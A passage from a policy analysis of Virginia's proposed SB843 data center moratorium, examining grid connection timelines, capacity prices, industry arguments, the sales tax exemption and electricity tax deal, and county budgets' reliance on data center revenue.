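Blackwell's letter gives Dominion's usual timetable. A developer that controls a site and has submitted an engineered site plan can ask for an engineering study, which takes 9 to 12 months. The developer then has 90 days to request a construction agreement and another 90 to sign it. Signing reserves the capacity and commits the developer to repay Dominion's spending if the project is canceled. After the developer pays a deposit, Dominion orders the equipment that takes longest to arrive, and the power typically comes on about three years after the order.

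| Step | Approved June 2027 | Blocked until July 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering study begins | July 2027 | July 2030 |
| Study finished | April–July 2028 | April–July 2031 |
| Construction agreement signed and equipment ordered | April–December 2028 | April–December 2031 |
| First power | April–December 2031 | April–December 2034 |
| First power if the study was finished before approval | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 |

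The last row matters because Dominion requires a site plan for the study but, according to Blackwell, not the county's approval of it. A developer can therefore complete the study while a county is still deciding. The second developer could probably do the same during the moratorium, since the utility does the study itself and the study needs no permit from a state agency. A developer willing to take a risk might even order equipment before July 2030 and shorten the delay to less than three years, but it might have to pay for that equipment if the legislature extended the ban.

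Actual dates could be later. In Stafford County, Dominion first presented the need for a new data center substation in December 2023 and presented its solution 22 months later, in October 2025. The project then went into the company's 2026 local transmission plan, according to Dominion Energy's *Dominion 2026 Submission of Supplemental Projects for Inclusion in the Local Plan* (2026). In early 2026, some Dominion customers faced a seven-year wait for power. If both facilities waited that long after approval, the first would get power in 2034 and the second in 2037.

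Data centers fill up with servers over several years, so neither facility would use its full capacity right away. The effect on the grid in the first year would be smaller than the contract suggests.

### Before 2030 and after

The ban on local approvals would therefore remove almost no demand before the middle of 2030. It would also do little to capacity prices before then. PJM holds its auctions in advance and bases them on forecasts, so a law can affect prices before it affects power use, but the forecast for 2028 or 2029 should barely change if the blocked projects would not have been running by then.

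The bill's electricity clauses could have an earlier effect, because they would delay data centers due to open between 2027 and 2030 that have local approval but still lack a state permit for generators or a dedicated power line. They would delay more projects if they turned out to cover ordinary connections to existing lines.

Data center projects totaling 7.1 gigawatts were in the construction stage in mid-2025. At the 2025 peak, data centers served by Dominion were using about 40% of the capacity in their service agreements. At that ratio, these projects would add nearly 3 gigawatts of demand. The bill would hold back only some of it, since many of the projects will have their permits or be running before July 2027.

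Stopping projects this late would also be the most expensive way to relieve the grid. By then, Dominion would have ordered equipment and might have half-built a substation. Under the construction agreements, the customer pays if a project is canceled, but a developer stopped by a new state law would surely dispute the charge.

After 2030, the effect of a pause would depend mainly on how much growth went ahead despite it. Blackwell writes that the service and construction agreements already signed are enough to support Dominion's forecast through 2045. If so, a three-year halt to new approvals would barely change demand. But this compares 16.9 gigawatts of contracted capacity with a forecast of actual use, and Blackwell stresses in the same letter that the two are different. At the 2025 ratio of use to contracted capacity, those contracts would produce only about 7 gigawatts of use. That ratio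 will rise as newer data centers fill up, but much of the growth in the 2030s would still have to come from projects that were in the engineering stage or had no contract, which a pause is most likely to delay.

That delay would help the grid only if supply kept growing during it. Clean Virginia's *The Path to Affordable Power* (2026) attributes rising costs to both data center demand and the slow connection of new power sources, and SB843 addresses only demand. PJM was studying requests to connect 45.4 gigawatts of new capacity in Virginia, though developers often drop such projects before construction. If Dominion kept building at its planned pace, it could catch up a little by 2033. If it cut its plans because fewer customers were coming, the shortage would return once approvals resumed. If it built everything and the data centers then went elsewhere, households could end up paying for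 unneeded plants.

Measures that apply to existing data centers could work sooner than a pause. Two laws signed in 2026, HB284 and SB371, direct the SCC to set up programs for data centers to adjust their power use to reduce strain on the grid (Virginia Conservation Network). Cutting demand by a few hundred megawatts on the hottest afternoon of 2028 would help the grid more that year than refusing new site plans in 2027.

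### If the data centers go to other states

The industry's warning that a moratorium would send investment elsewhere also matters for bills, because some of the nearest alternatives, such as Maryland, Pennsylvania and Ohio, are in PJM too. A data center in Ohio competes for much of the same capacity as one in Loudoun. PJM's independent market monitor has attributed roughly half the cost of the three auctions through 2027/28 to data centers across the region, including some not yet built. If every project that SB843 blocked moved to another PJM state, Virginians would lose much of the relief on capacity prices that the pause was supposed to bring.

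Dominion's customers would keep some of the savings from a pause. When transmission lines can't bring enough power into an area, PJM sets a higher price there. In the 2025/26 capacity auction, Dominion's area paid about $444 per megawatt per day, while most of the region paid about $270. Less demand in Northern Virginia would make another price gap less likely. It would also reduce the need for new local substations and lines, and for power plants that Dominion builds and its customers pay for.

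Virginia would still pay for part of the regional network. PJM divides half the cost of its largest new lines among all its utilities according to their share of peak demand, and charges the other half to the areas that benefit most from each line. If data centers moved to Ohio, Virginia's share of both halves would probably fall, but Dominion's customers would help pay for some of the big lines built to serve Ohio.

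Virginians would get more relief if projects left PJM, for example for Georgia or Texas, because those projects would no longer compete in the same capacity market. If projects waited until July 2030 instead, the relief would last only until they connected. Developers would probably do some of each. Those who need to be close to the existing data centers in Loudoun have the strongest reason to wait, while those building large sites for training AI models can more easily go wherever power is available first.

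## The data center industry and business groups

The Data Center Coalition, the trade association of data center owners and operators, opposes any statewide moratorium. Nicole Riley, its director of Virginia government affairs, restated that position in November 2026, a month after Perry released SB843. Quoted in Heckt's report on the Hanover rally, she called "a top-down, statewide moratorium" the wrong way to regulate the industry and warned that states that appear "closed for business" risk losing investment, well-paid jobs and tax revenue to their neighbors. She was responding to the general campaign for a pause and did not discuss SB843's provisions.

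Riley had made the same argument before the bill existed. Earlier in 2026, Senator Glen Sturtevant, a Republican from the Chesterfield area, asked Governor Spanberger to halt data center approvals by executive order. Riley replied that moratoriums signal to data centers and "other significant economic development projects" that an area is closed, according to WTKR's *Virginia state senator calls for data center moratorium*.

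In November she added that many local governments, economic developers, business leaders and labor unions shared the coalition's view, but named none. No public response to SB843 has surfaced from the Virginia Chamber of Commerce, the Northern Virginia Technology Council, the construction unions, Dominion Energy or large operators such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All have money at stake. Union electricians wire data centers, Dominion earns a return on the plants and lines it builds to serve them, and the operators could lose three years of expansion.

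### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

The industry's main economic evidence comes from a 2024 study by JLARC, which estimated that data centers add $9.1 billion a year to Virginia's GDP and support 74,000 jobs, with a combined labor income of $5.5 billion. Riley has cited more than 79,000 jobs. A January 2025 story by the public radio service Radio IQ mistakenly treats the $9 billion as a measure of how profitable data centers are. GDP counts the value of everything produced in the state, including wages. The $9.1 billion is a little over 1% of Virginia's total GDP.

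The 74,000 jobs include those at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where data center workers spend their pay. Labor income averages about $74,000 per job, close to average pay in Virginia. Some electricians and engineers earn much more, but "high-wage jobs" somewhat overstates the pay of the group as a whole.

Most of the benefit comes from construction. JLARC found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at peak. Once open, it employs about 50 people full-time, roughly half of them contractors. The coalition often cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that each data center job supports six more in the wider economy. At that rate, the finished building would support about 350 jobs, including its own 50.

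The industry can therefore keep its jobs total near 74,000 only by continuing to build. This makes Riley's warning about jobs more credible, because a ban on approvals would affect the part of the industry that employs the most people. It also weakens her claim about long-term benefits, because the construction jobs on each project end within a couple of years with or without a moratorium.

After 1 July 2027, construction crews could continue working on projects that already had every approval they needed. It is less clear what would happen to projects still waiting for a building permit. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reported that SB843 would block building permits, but more detailed summaries of the bill don't list them. If the bill does block them, crews could run short of work by about the end of 2028, as they finished the buildings already under way. If it doesn't, a developer approved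 in June 2027 might wait until 2029 to start building, and work would probably be scarcest around 2030 or a little later, after crews had finished the approved projects and before they started on those the moratorium had delayed. Some workers could move to housing or to the gas plants and solar farms that Dominion plans to build. Contractors that build only data centers would have more difficulty.

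Workers who run existing data centers would keep their jobs. Their employers would also continue to replace old servers during the moratorium, since this requires none of the approvals that SB843 would block. Spending on these replacements is a substantial part of what companies invest in Virginia.

### Would investment leave Virginia?

The coalition gave a similar warning to Montgomery County, Maryland, in May 2026, when Councilmember Will Jawando proposed a two-year halt to data center building permits. Khara Boender, the coalition's director of state policy, said there was "a large likelihood they will go to surrounding localities" that were more welcoming (FOX 5 DC's *Montgomery County considers 2-year data center moratorium bill*). Jawando replied that "you can't unbuild these things."

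Several surrounding localities then became less welcoming. Venable reported that after Montgomery paused new permit applications in June, Prince George's County adopted a two-year moratorium in early July, and Frederick and Baltimore counties also adopted pauses. Frederick and Prince George's both border Montgomery. By July, Montgomery's council was considering a bill to extend its pause to 18 months and limit the size of data centers.

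Boender's warning is most convincing when one county acts alone. A developer turned away by Montgomery in May could try a neighboring county, but by July fewer of them were open to data centers. Loudoun, across the Potomac, was still an option, though SB843 would block new data centers there too.

If only Loudoun County stopped approvals and a project moved to Stafford County, Virginia would keep the jobs and the state taxes. Under SB843, a developer unwilling to wait would have to build in another state. Fewer developers would do that, because it is harder than moving one county over, but Virginia would lose all the jobs and taxes that each of them would have brought.

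New York is the only state where a pause resembling SB843 is already in force. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order pausing state permits for very large ("hyperscale") data centers for up to a year (McGuireWoods (2026)). A month earlier, the legislature had passed a 12-month freeze on permits. *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban (2026)) described that freeze as potentially the first statewide moratorium in the nation. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban (2026)) reported that by early December a bill with stringent regulations was on its way to Hochul, and that many upstate residents wanted her to sign it.

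| | Montgomery County | Prince George's County | New York | SB843 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six months; 18 proposed | Two years | Up to one year | Three years |
| Where it applies | One county | One county | Whole state | Whole state |
| What it pauses | New permit applications | New data centers | State permits for very large data centers | State and local approvals for new data centers |

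New York's politicians evidently don't fear that they have gone too far, but that doesn't show whether developers have left. All these pauses are less than six months old, and a large data center takes years to plan, so it is too early to measure their effect on investment. They are also much milder than SB843. A developer can spend a one-year pause on design work and lose little time, but a three-year pause is long enough that the developer could miss the date by which a customer needs the computers running.

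Virginia also has far more to lose than Maryland. FOX 5 DC reported that Maryland has about 50 data centers and Virginia has more than 600. However, that concentration gives some companies a reason to stay in Virginia.

The best evidence for the coalition's warning comes from research on taxes. JLARC estimated that at least 90% of Virginia's data center investment would not have happened there without the sales tax exemption, and more than 35 other states offer something similar. If companies would go elsewhere to avoid a sales tax of about 6% on their equipment, many would surely go elsewhere to avoid a three-year ban. However, JLARC could not observe what companies would have done without the exemption. Its estimate also concerns a tax that companies would pay on every equipment purchase for as long as they stayed, and a company that owns land in Loudoun might accept a delay more readily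 than a permanent increase in costs.

Riley's claim that a moratorium would scare off other industries is the weakest part of her case, and she offered no evidence for it in either statement. A food company or a drugmaker might worry that Virginia would restrict its industry next, but it might also find land, electricians and grid capacity easier to get. Andrew Clark of the Home Builders Association of Virginia told a Senate committee in January 2026 that data centers were outbidding residential developers in much of Northern Virginia, and that localities were asking whether the grid could support more housing. His association took no position on the bill under discussion, Roem's SB94, but his answer shows that Virginia's businesses have differing interests in data center growth.

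### Whether the bill singles out one industry

At the same hearing, Riley testified that SB94, which would have confined new data centers to industrial land, unfairly targeted one industry over other large projects (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia State Senator Seeks to Keep Future Data Centers Away From Residential Areas* (2026)). Electrical workers' unions also opposed the bill. Riley's objection applies more strongly to SB843, which would stop new data centers throughout the state.

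Roem replied that modern data centers, especially those built for AI, "are industrial use" and that localities should classify them that way. The committee sided with her 8–5, with one abstention.

The best reason to treat data centers differently is how much electricity they use. A 100-megawatt campus running steadily uses as much power as about 73,000 typical Virginia households. No other industry in the state is requesting nearly as much power, and data centers account for nearly all the growth in demand that JLARC expected.

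Heavy electricity use is a better reason to regulate all large power users than to regulate data centers alone. Dominion's GS-5 rate class applies to customers in any industry whose demand is large and steady. Without a minimum size, SB843 could block a hospital's small server building while allowing a 200-megawatt steel mill.

The coalition has accepted some special treatment for heavy users of power. In January Riley recommended Senator Adam Ebbin's SB130, which would let localities require environmental and sound studies before they approve data centers. She called it "the best approach" to giving localities more tools for "high energy use facilities." But on 10 February she testified against Delegate Thomas's HB155, the bill to have the SCC check that the grid could carry each new user above 25 megawatts. She argued that it would add roadblocks for an industry that already needs several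 permits, Mountain Media News reported. The coalition preferred local study requirements to a state ruling that could stop a project. Because HB155 set its threshold by power use, objections to singling out one industry can't fully explain that position.

### The fight over the sales tax exemption

Data centers also receive special tax treatment. Since 2010, Virginia has let operators that meet investment and job-creation targets buy or lease computer equipment and software without paying sales tax. The exemption runs until 2035. It saved companies $928.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to a JLARC figure cited in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026). By the most recent fiscal year, the savings had reached $1.6 billion (*Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks*, Bloomberg Tax, 2026).

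In February 2026 the two chambers of the General Assembly proposed different changes in their budgets, and both would have hurt the industry. The Senate wanted to end the exemption on 1 January 2027. The House of Delegates wanted to keep it until 2035 for data centers that met new environmental standards:

- They would remove on-site generators that emit carbon dioxide, other than backup generators, by July 2027.
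- They would meet clean energy targets ten years earlier than Dominion has to.
- They would install cleaner backup generators, known as Tier 4, by July 2031.

The coalition said that the House's standards were unattainable and would disqualify many existing data centers, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia General Assembly proposes to eliminate sales and use tax exemption* (2026). The objection was reasonable for the first deadline, because a company that had installed gas turbines when it could not get grid power would have had little more than a year to replace them. It was much weaker for the generator standard, which allowed five years.

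On 9 March, 55 businesses and organizations sent legislators a letter opposing the Senate's plan. The signers included the Virginia Chamber, regional chambers from Loudoun, Prince William and Richmond, local economic development groups, and construction and manufacturing firms. They wrote that the industry had invested $80 billion in Virginia in two years and had generated $5.3 billion in state and local taxes (Virginia Chamber of Commerce's *Virginia Businesses and Business Leaders Urge General Assembly to Protect State’s Economy* (2026)).

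The $80 billion investment figure overstates what Virginians receive. It averages $40 billion a year, more than four times JLARC's estimate of the industry's yearly contribution to the state's GDP. The two figures cover different years, but most of the gap exists because much of the money buys servers and chips made outside Virginia. If a company installs $1 billion worth of imported servers in Ashburn, the full amount counts as investment in Virginia, though most of the money goes to manufacturers elsewhere.

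The Virginia Chamber cites a state Department of Taxation finding that the industry generated $2.1 billion more in taxes than the exemption cost. JLARC, however, found that the state recovered only about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue it gave up. Both can be right because the $5.3 billion in taxes behind the Chamber's figure includes taxes paid to counties, which collect large sums on the servers themselves, while the state bears most of the cost of the exemption. State and local governments together can therefore gain revenue even though the state loses money. Both results would be worse if the exemption was decisive for fewer than 90% of the data centers.

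The signers' best argument was that companies in every industry would "question Virginia's reliability as a partner" if the state ended its exemption agreements early. Every company that uses the exemption has signed an agreement with the state that runs to 2035 and commits the company to investment and hiring targets. The Senate would have ended those agreements nine months after the letter.

This argument is much weaker against SB843. The agreements concern taxes, and the chamber's account of them mentions no promise that a county will approve a particular building. A company that still had to build to meet its targets could fairly complain that the state had made this impossible, but the legislature could fix that by extending the deadline.

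### The budget deal and the new electricity tax

The House and Senate argued over the exemption for about four months, and Virginia came within days of its first government shutdown. The Franklin News-Post reported that House Democrats and Governor Spanberger opposed repeal because they thought it would break a state promise and damage Virginia's reputation with businesses. Senator Louise Lucas, who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, led the push for repeal.

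The Senate passed the compromise 23–16 and the House passed it 71–22 on 22 June 2026 (Cardinal News' *General Assembly passes a budget, consumption tax for data centers included* (2026)), and Spanberger signed it on 30 June. The compromise kept the exemption and dropped the House's environmental standards, as Bisnow noted. In return, data centers pay a new tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on their electricity until 30 June 2028. Lucas said the deal "made the data centers pay their fair share" (WTOP's *Virginia House, Senate approve budget just days before potential partial government shutdown* (2026)).

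| | Sales tax exemption | What data centers would give in return |
|---|---|---|
| Senate plan | Ends 1 January 2027 | Full sales tax on equipment |
| House plan | Continues to 2035 | Stricter rules on clean energy and generators |
| Final budget | Continues to 2035 | Electricity tax for two years, up to $600 million a year |

A campus that uses 100 megawatts around the clock would owe about $9.6 million a year before any refund. The tax also covers power that a data center generates for itself, so operators can't avoid it by leaving the grid. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the state keeps no more than $600 million a year and refunds the rest, minus administrative costs, in proportion to what each operator paid.

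Collections reach the $600 million cap when data centers across Virginia use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, an average of 6.2 gigawatts. Beyond that point, a new data center adds almost nothing to the state's revenue from this tax, and existing operators get larger refunds instead. SB843 would therefore cost the state little or nothing in electricity tax, especially since the tax expires a year after the moratorium would begin, before the pause could hold back much demand.

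If the exemption stays near $1.6 billion a year, data center companies as a group still gain about $1 billion a year after paying the new tax. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* puts the exemption at nearly $2 billion, which would make the gain larger. The deal favors companies that are still expanding, because operators pay the tax on the power they use and benefit from the exemption when they buy equipment. A small operator that doesn't qualify for the exemption still has to pay the tax.

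The Senate also gained from the compromise. It had originally budgeted for nearly $1 billion from ending the exemption, according to a March story carried by ArcaMax. If that figure covered the whole two-year budget, the compromise will bring in more, about $1.2 billion.

### The industry's influence before the 2027 session

Under the deal, the industry kept its most valuable benefit even though one chamber had voted to end it. It also avoided the House's environmental standards, which reform groups had wanted for years. But it could not avoid a new tax that, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia rewrites its AI data center tax bargain* (2026), is widely regarded as the first of its kind in the nation. TaxProf Blog attributes the deal to industry lobbying, bargaining among legislators and increasingly organized public opposition to data centers.

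It is unclear how much of this resulted from the industry's lobbying and donations. Virginia doesn't limit campaign contributions and lets companies give directly to candidates. No reliable total for the industry's spending on the exemption fight has surfaced, and one would be hard to calculate because companies such as Amazon and Dominion have many other interests in Richmond. The industry's allies also had their own motives. For example, a governor who wants to attract employers has good reason to honor agreements the state has signed, regardless of who donated to the campaign.

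The fight is only a rough guide to SB843's chances. A senator can want more tax revenue from data centers without wanting to stop their construction, and some may prefer a growing industry that pays more. The industry also has not yet had to defeat a moratorium in a close vote. Legislators dropped HB1515 early in the 2026 session, to the disappointment of the Piedmont Environmental Council (*A Renewed Call to Pass Data Center Reform Legislation*). Opponents of SB843 have the easier task because either chamber or a veto can stop the bill, and in August Spanberger said communities should make these decisions (FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County weighs data center pause as Spanberger opposes statewide ban*).

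Public opinion has become a bigger problem for the industry. McGuireWoods, a large law firm, wrote in September 2026 that opposition to data centers now reflects "a structural political shift" and cited a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their communities.

The tax exemption is also at risk. *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the budget directs a joint subcommittee on tax policy to review the exemption, and that state senators have vowed to keep trying to repeal it. The coalition may therefore have to defend both the exemption and new approvals in the same session. Legislators could then offer to drop the moratorium if the industry accepted environmental conditions on the exemption like those it defeated in June.

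## How county budgets depend on data centers

Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax, but its counties tax the equipment and the buildings every year. SB843 would leave nearly all of the counties' current data center revenue unchanged. It would delay growth in that revenue, mostly from about 2031 onward, and some counties already rely on growth from projects that have not opened.

### Two taxes at very different rates

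The real estate tax applies to the land, the building and its fixtures, such as generators, chillers and batteries. According to the Virginia General Assembly's *Real Property Tax* (2026), counties must value these fixtures at cost less depreciation, not by the income they produce. The computer equipment tax applies to servers and network gear in the building on 1 January.

Loudoun charges $0.805 per $100 of value on real estate and $4.15 on data center equipment, and the equipment rate will stay the same through 2027, according to Blue Ridge Leader. The county taxes servers on a set share of their original cost, and that share falls as they age. Robert Wertz, the county's Commissioner of the Revenue, changed the shares from January 2026, after consultants had compared them with market values and other localities' schedules (Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes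 Effective Jan. 1*). The new shares are 60% in the first year, then 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, and 5% from the sixth year on, according to the tax consultancy DMA. The old shares began at 50% and fell by ten points a year.

Prince William County raised its equipment tax rate from $4.15 to $4.50 for 2026 and cut its real estate tax rate from $0.906 to $0.865, according to its *Budget Summary* (2026). Supervisor Kenny Boddye, who proposed the equipment increase, said it shifted more of the tax burden "off of residents and onto data centers" (Occoquan District's *Adopted FY27 Budget Lowers Taxes, Delivers on Community Needs*).

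| | Loudoun | Prince William |
|---|---|---|
| Real estate rate per $100 | $0.805 | $0.865 |
| Computer equipment rate per $100 | $4.15 | $4.50 |
| Taxable share of a server's cost in its first year | 60% | 50% |
| Lowest taxable share | 5% | 5% |
| Yearly tax on a data center building valued at $100 million | $805,000 | $865,000 |
| First-year tax on $100 million of servers | $2.49 million | $2.25 million |

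New servers in Loudoun bring in about three times as much tax revenue as a building of equal value. By their fourth year they bring in less than the building, so equipment tax revenue stays high only if companies keep buying new servers.

According to City Journal, Loudoun County is counting on $879 million from data center equipment and $417 million from data center real estate in its fiscal 2027 budget, which covers July 2026 to June 2027.

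The split between equipment and real estate taxes is much closer in Prince William County. Its *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026) lists $218.1 million from computers, $23.3 million from furniture and other business equipment, and $221.8 million from real estate. One reason is probably that the county also taxes about 4,000 acres of vacant land set aside for data centers. Another is that some of its newest buildings opened without a full set of servers.

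### What the counties collect

Loudoun's data center revenue grew from $150 million in 2015 to $1.1 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*.

In September 2026, FOX 5 DC's *Data center plan* put the year's data center revenue at about $1.2 billion, or nearly 40% of the county's budget. That percentage appears to come from the previous year's budget. When County Administrator Tim Hemstreet presented the fiscal 2026 proposal in February 2025, he said data centers generated 38% of general fund revenue (Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*). The general fund pays for most county services and also receives state aid and fees.

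The total for fiscal 2027 is nearly $1.3 billion. Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a civic group's analysis, puts this at 45% of local taxes. The share is higher partly because revenue grew 14% and partly because it is measured against local taxes, which total less than general fund revenue.

This money has helped Loudoun cut its real estate tax rate from $1.285 in fiscal 2012. *Workloads Watts Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025), a presentation for the county's economic development department, calculates that the cut saves the average homeowner about $3,531 a year. The calculation applies the 2012 rate to today's average home value of $735,800. That probably overstates the saving, because the county might well have lowered the rate anyway as home values rose. The average homeowner's real estate tax bill will still rise by about $141 in 2026.

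Prince William County collected $465.9 million from data centers in tax year 2025, including fees, up from $293.7 million a year earlier and $22.9 million in 2016. About $24 million of the latest increase came from a higher tax rate on equipment. The 2025 total equals about 24% of the $1.95 billion in general revenue the county expects for fiscal 2027. Data centers' share that year will probably be higher, because the county expects their payments to keep rising. County schools receive 57% of general revenue under a standing agreement.

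Louisa County, between Richmond and Charlottesville, is much smaller, with a fiscal 2027 budget of $201 million. None of its data centers is operating yet, but early revenue from those under construction helped the supervisors cut the personal property tax rate from $2.43 to $2.07 per $100 (Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*). Supervisor Toni Williams said the current campuses could eventually pay more in taxes than the county's whole operating budget, "if the General Assembly doesn't screw this up." He made the comment before Perry released SB843, and he gave no figures for the projection.

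Some localities direct data center revenue to particular purposes. Henrico County, outside Richmond, uses it to help first-time homebuyers. Royal Examiner's *As Virginia Officials Weigh Data Center Pushback* reported that the county's fund had approved 472 homes and completed 85 deals. Leesburg, a town inside Loudoun, put $2.96 million from its own data center equipment tax into its fiscal year 2027 budget, about half for road paving (Town of Leesburg's *Leesburg Town Council Adopts Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*).

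### $100 million of servers over five years

Suppose a company installs $100 million of servers in Loudoun and never replaces them. At current rates, it pays $2.49 million in tax in the first year and $415,000 in the fifth. Now suppose it replaces a fifth of the original servers each year, at the same price, starting after the first tax bill.

| Tax year | No replacement | A fifth replaced each year |
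|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,490,000 | $2,490,000 |
| 2 | $1,867,500 | $1,992,000 |
| 3 | $1,245,000 | $1,618,500 |
| 4 | $622,500 | $1,369,500 |
| 5 | $415,000 | $1,328,000 |
| Five-year total | $6,640,000 | $8,798,000 |

If the company keeps replacing its equipment, the tax levels off at $1,328,000 a year, as long as prices, rates and the company's replacement practices don't change. Without replacement, the tax falls to $207,500 in the sixth year.

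In the steady state, the company pays tax on 32% of its servers' original cost. That is close to the actual figure across Prince William County in 2025, when the taxable value of data centers' business equipment was about 28% of its purchase price.

SB843 would let companies keep replacing servers, so Loudoun would keep collecting the $1,328,000 a year in the example, plus the tax on the building. The county would also gain revenue whenever a company filled empty halls in a building that was already open.

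A moratorium would delay a county's revenue from new data centers. A data center brings in the most equipment tax soon after it fills up, when all its servers are new, and a county where several open every year keeps collecting these high early payments. If openings stopped, the average server would be older, so the county's equipment tax revenue could fall even if every existing data center stayed open and kept replacing its servers.

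### When the delay would reach county budgets

The moratorium would take years to affect equipment taxes. On Dominion's usual timetable, a data center approved in July 2027 would get power in mid-2030 at the earliest. Its first servers would be in place on 1 January 2031, and Prince William would count the tax on them in fiscal 2032, the year after the county's current five-year plan ends.

That plan already assumes slow growth after fiscal 2027. Prince William County's *Revenues* (2026) forecasts $334.7 million from the tax on all business equipment in fiscal 2027, 54% more than in the previous budget, and then increases of only 2% to 4% a year. The ban on local approvals should therefore barely affect this part of the plan. The exceptions would be new buildings on campuses that already have power, which could open before 2030, and projects still waiting for a state permit.

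The moratorium would affect real estate tax revenue earlier, because the county taxes partly finished buildings. The county expects revenue from all real estate to grow by 26% between fiscal 2027 and 2031, and data centers accounted for more than 90% of commercial growth in 2025. Seventeen data centers were under construction at the end of that year. Those with all their permits could continue, but fewer new ones would follow.

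Land values could fall even sooner. Prince William assesses vacant data center land mainly from recent sales, which ranged from about $2.3 million to $3.8 million an acre for tax year 2025. It valued the vacant land at $5.2 billion, which yields about $45 million a year in taxes at the current rate. If a moratorium lowered prices by a fifth, the county would lose about $9 million a year. Approved buildings might gain value, however, because tenants would have fewer alternatives.

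No official estimate of what SB843 or HB1515 would cost the state or localities has been found. An official estimate might not be very informative. The Maryland General Assembly's fiscal note on a moratorium bill there found no direct effect on state or local finances, because the bill did not change any tax, and noted only that it would affect revenue indirectly.

Based on Prince William County's averages and current tax rates, a typical 250,000-square-foot data center there would pay roughly $4.9 million a year in taxes on its computers and $3.4 million on its real estate. A three-year delay would postpone about $25 million in revenue, minus any taxes the owner paid on the empty land in the meantime. If the developer built in Ohio instead, the county would lose that revenue permanently.

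### Counties with many data centers and counties with none

Prince William County counted 55 completed data centers in 2025. During a moratorium, it would still collect tax on all of them, and revenue would grow as companies filled the newer ones with equipment. The county could also raise its tax rate on data center equipment again. The rate was $1.25 per $100 until 2019, and the latest increase, to $4.50, should bring in another $22 million a year. Owners can't easily move a building, but they can install new servers in another state if the rate gets too high.

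Bedford County, in the foothills east of Roanoke, did not allow data centers under its zoning when it commented on an earlier data center bill in January 2025. It therefore reported no fiscal impact, according to the Virginia General Assembly's collected responses. Charlotte County, farther southeast, reported "minimal interest" from developers. If neither county's situation has changed, SB843 would cost them little or nothing. It would keep them from attracting a first data center before July 2030, but Bedford would also have to change its zoning to allow one.

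A county that badly wants its first data center would lose more from the moratorium than one that already has some. It would have no existing servers to tax during the pause, and a first project can greatly enlarge a small budget. But it also would not have hired staff or cut taxes based on data center revenue.

Louisa County's three data center projects were approved, planned or under construction in early 2026, so SB843 could delay some of their buildings while allowing others to open and start generating revenue for the county.

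The supervisors considered a one-time rebate before choosing the rate cut. Williams preferred the cut because it continues each year unless the board reverses it. That is better for residents if the revenue arrives on time. If the revenue arrives three years late, a rebate would be easier to stop, because restoring the old rate would require a vote to raise taxes.

### Relying on one industry

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat whose district includes Loudoun, has warned that local and state leaders may be becoming too reliant on data center revenue. His concern is what happens to public services if that revenue stops growing. Before she released SB843, Perry raised a concern about the buildings' effect on the county, fearing that Loudoun would become so wealthy from data centers "that no one is going to want to live there" (SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads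 in Virginia*).

In the server example, the tax on companies' existing servers would fall by 83% in four years if they stopped buying new ones. A complete halt is unlikely, but companies can also reduce tax revenue by keeping servers longer. Prince William's finance staff report that the usual life of a server has grown from three or four years to five or six, or longer. They say this makes revenue more stable, and it does reduce year-to-year swings. But under Loudoun's schedule, a $100 million set of servers yields about $1.56 million a year on a steady four-year replacement cycle and $1.14 million on a six-year cycle.

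Loudoun's new schedule adds to the risk because the county collects more of the total tax in the first year, so its revenue rises and falls more sharply with purchases.

Counties that now depend on data centers used to depend more on homeowners. Homes made up 81% of Loudoun's tax base in 2007 and about half in 2024, according to Rizer's figures. Home values usually change more slowly than a technology company's spending plans, but a county that relies on them has to collect more from residents whenever its costs rise.

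Data centers supply 69% of the growth in tax revenue in Loudoun County's fiscal 2027 budget, which adds 234 staff positions and $105 million in local funding for schools. These costs will continue every year. A pause would make data centers' share of the budget rise less in the early 2030s, but the county would have to cover more of its rising costs from other taxes or slow its spending.

Both counties have reserves, though these are small compared with the revenue at risk:

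- Loudoun has a Revenue Stabilization Fund. The fiscal 2026 proposal listed $80 million for it plus another $47.7 million, which together equal about a tenth of one year's data center taxes.
- Prince William keeps 7.5% of general fund revenue as an unassigned balance, which it wants to double, and another 2% to stabilize revenue. That comes to roughly $200 million, less than half of what data centers paid in 2025.

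*Data centers*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, suggested that Loudoun set aside 1% of its data center taxes each year in a "fiscal resiliency fund." The article projected that the fund would reach about $156 million after ten years. That would replace less than two months of the revenue Loudoun expects in fiscal 2027.

Limits on spending would do more. According to Loudoun Coalition, the county now aims to keep its dependence on data center revenue from rising, because the supervisors recognize that the data center buildout will end. Its targets would gradually lower the growth of operating spending to 5% a year. It is also using "excess" data center revenue for construction it would otherwise fund with debt. Local taxes will pay for $1.25 billion of its latest six-year building program, up from $903 million in the program two years earlier. If data center revenue falls short, borrowing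 more or postponing a road would be much easier than laying off teachers.

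## What county boards have said and done

No county board appears to have taken a public position on SB843, and neither does the Virginia Association of Counties, which lobbies for county governments, appear to have responded to it. A board could have discussed the bill without attracting press coverage. Several localities have slowed data center development on their own authority. On 17 November 2026, five weeks after Perry released the bill, the supervisors of Loudoun, Perry's county, voted for a year-long pause on data center applications.

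### How Loudoun ended by-right approval

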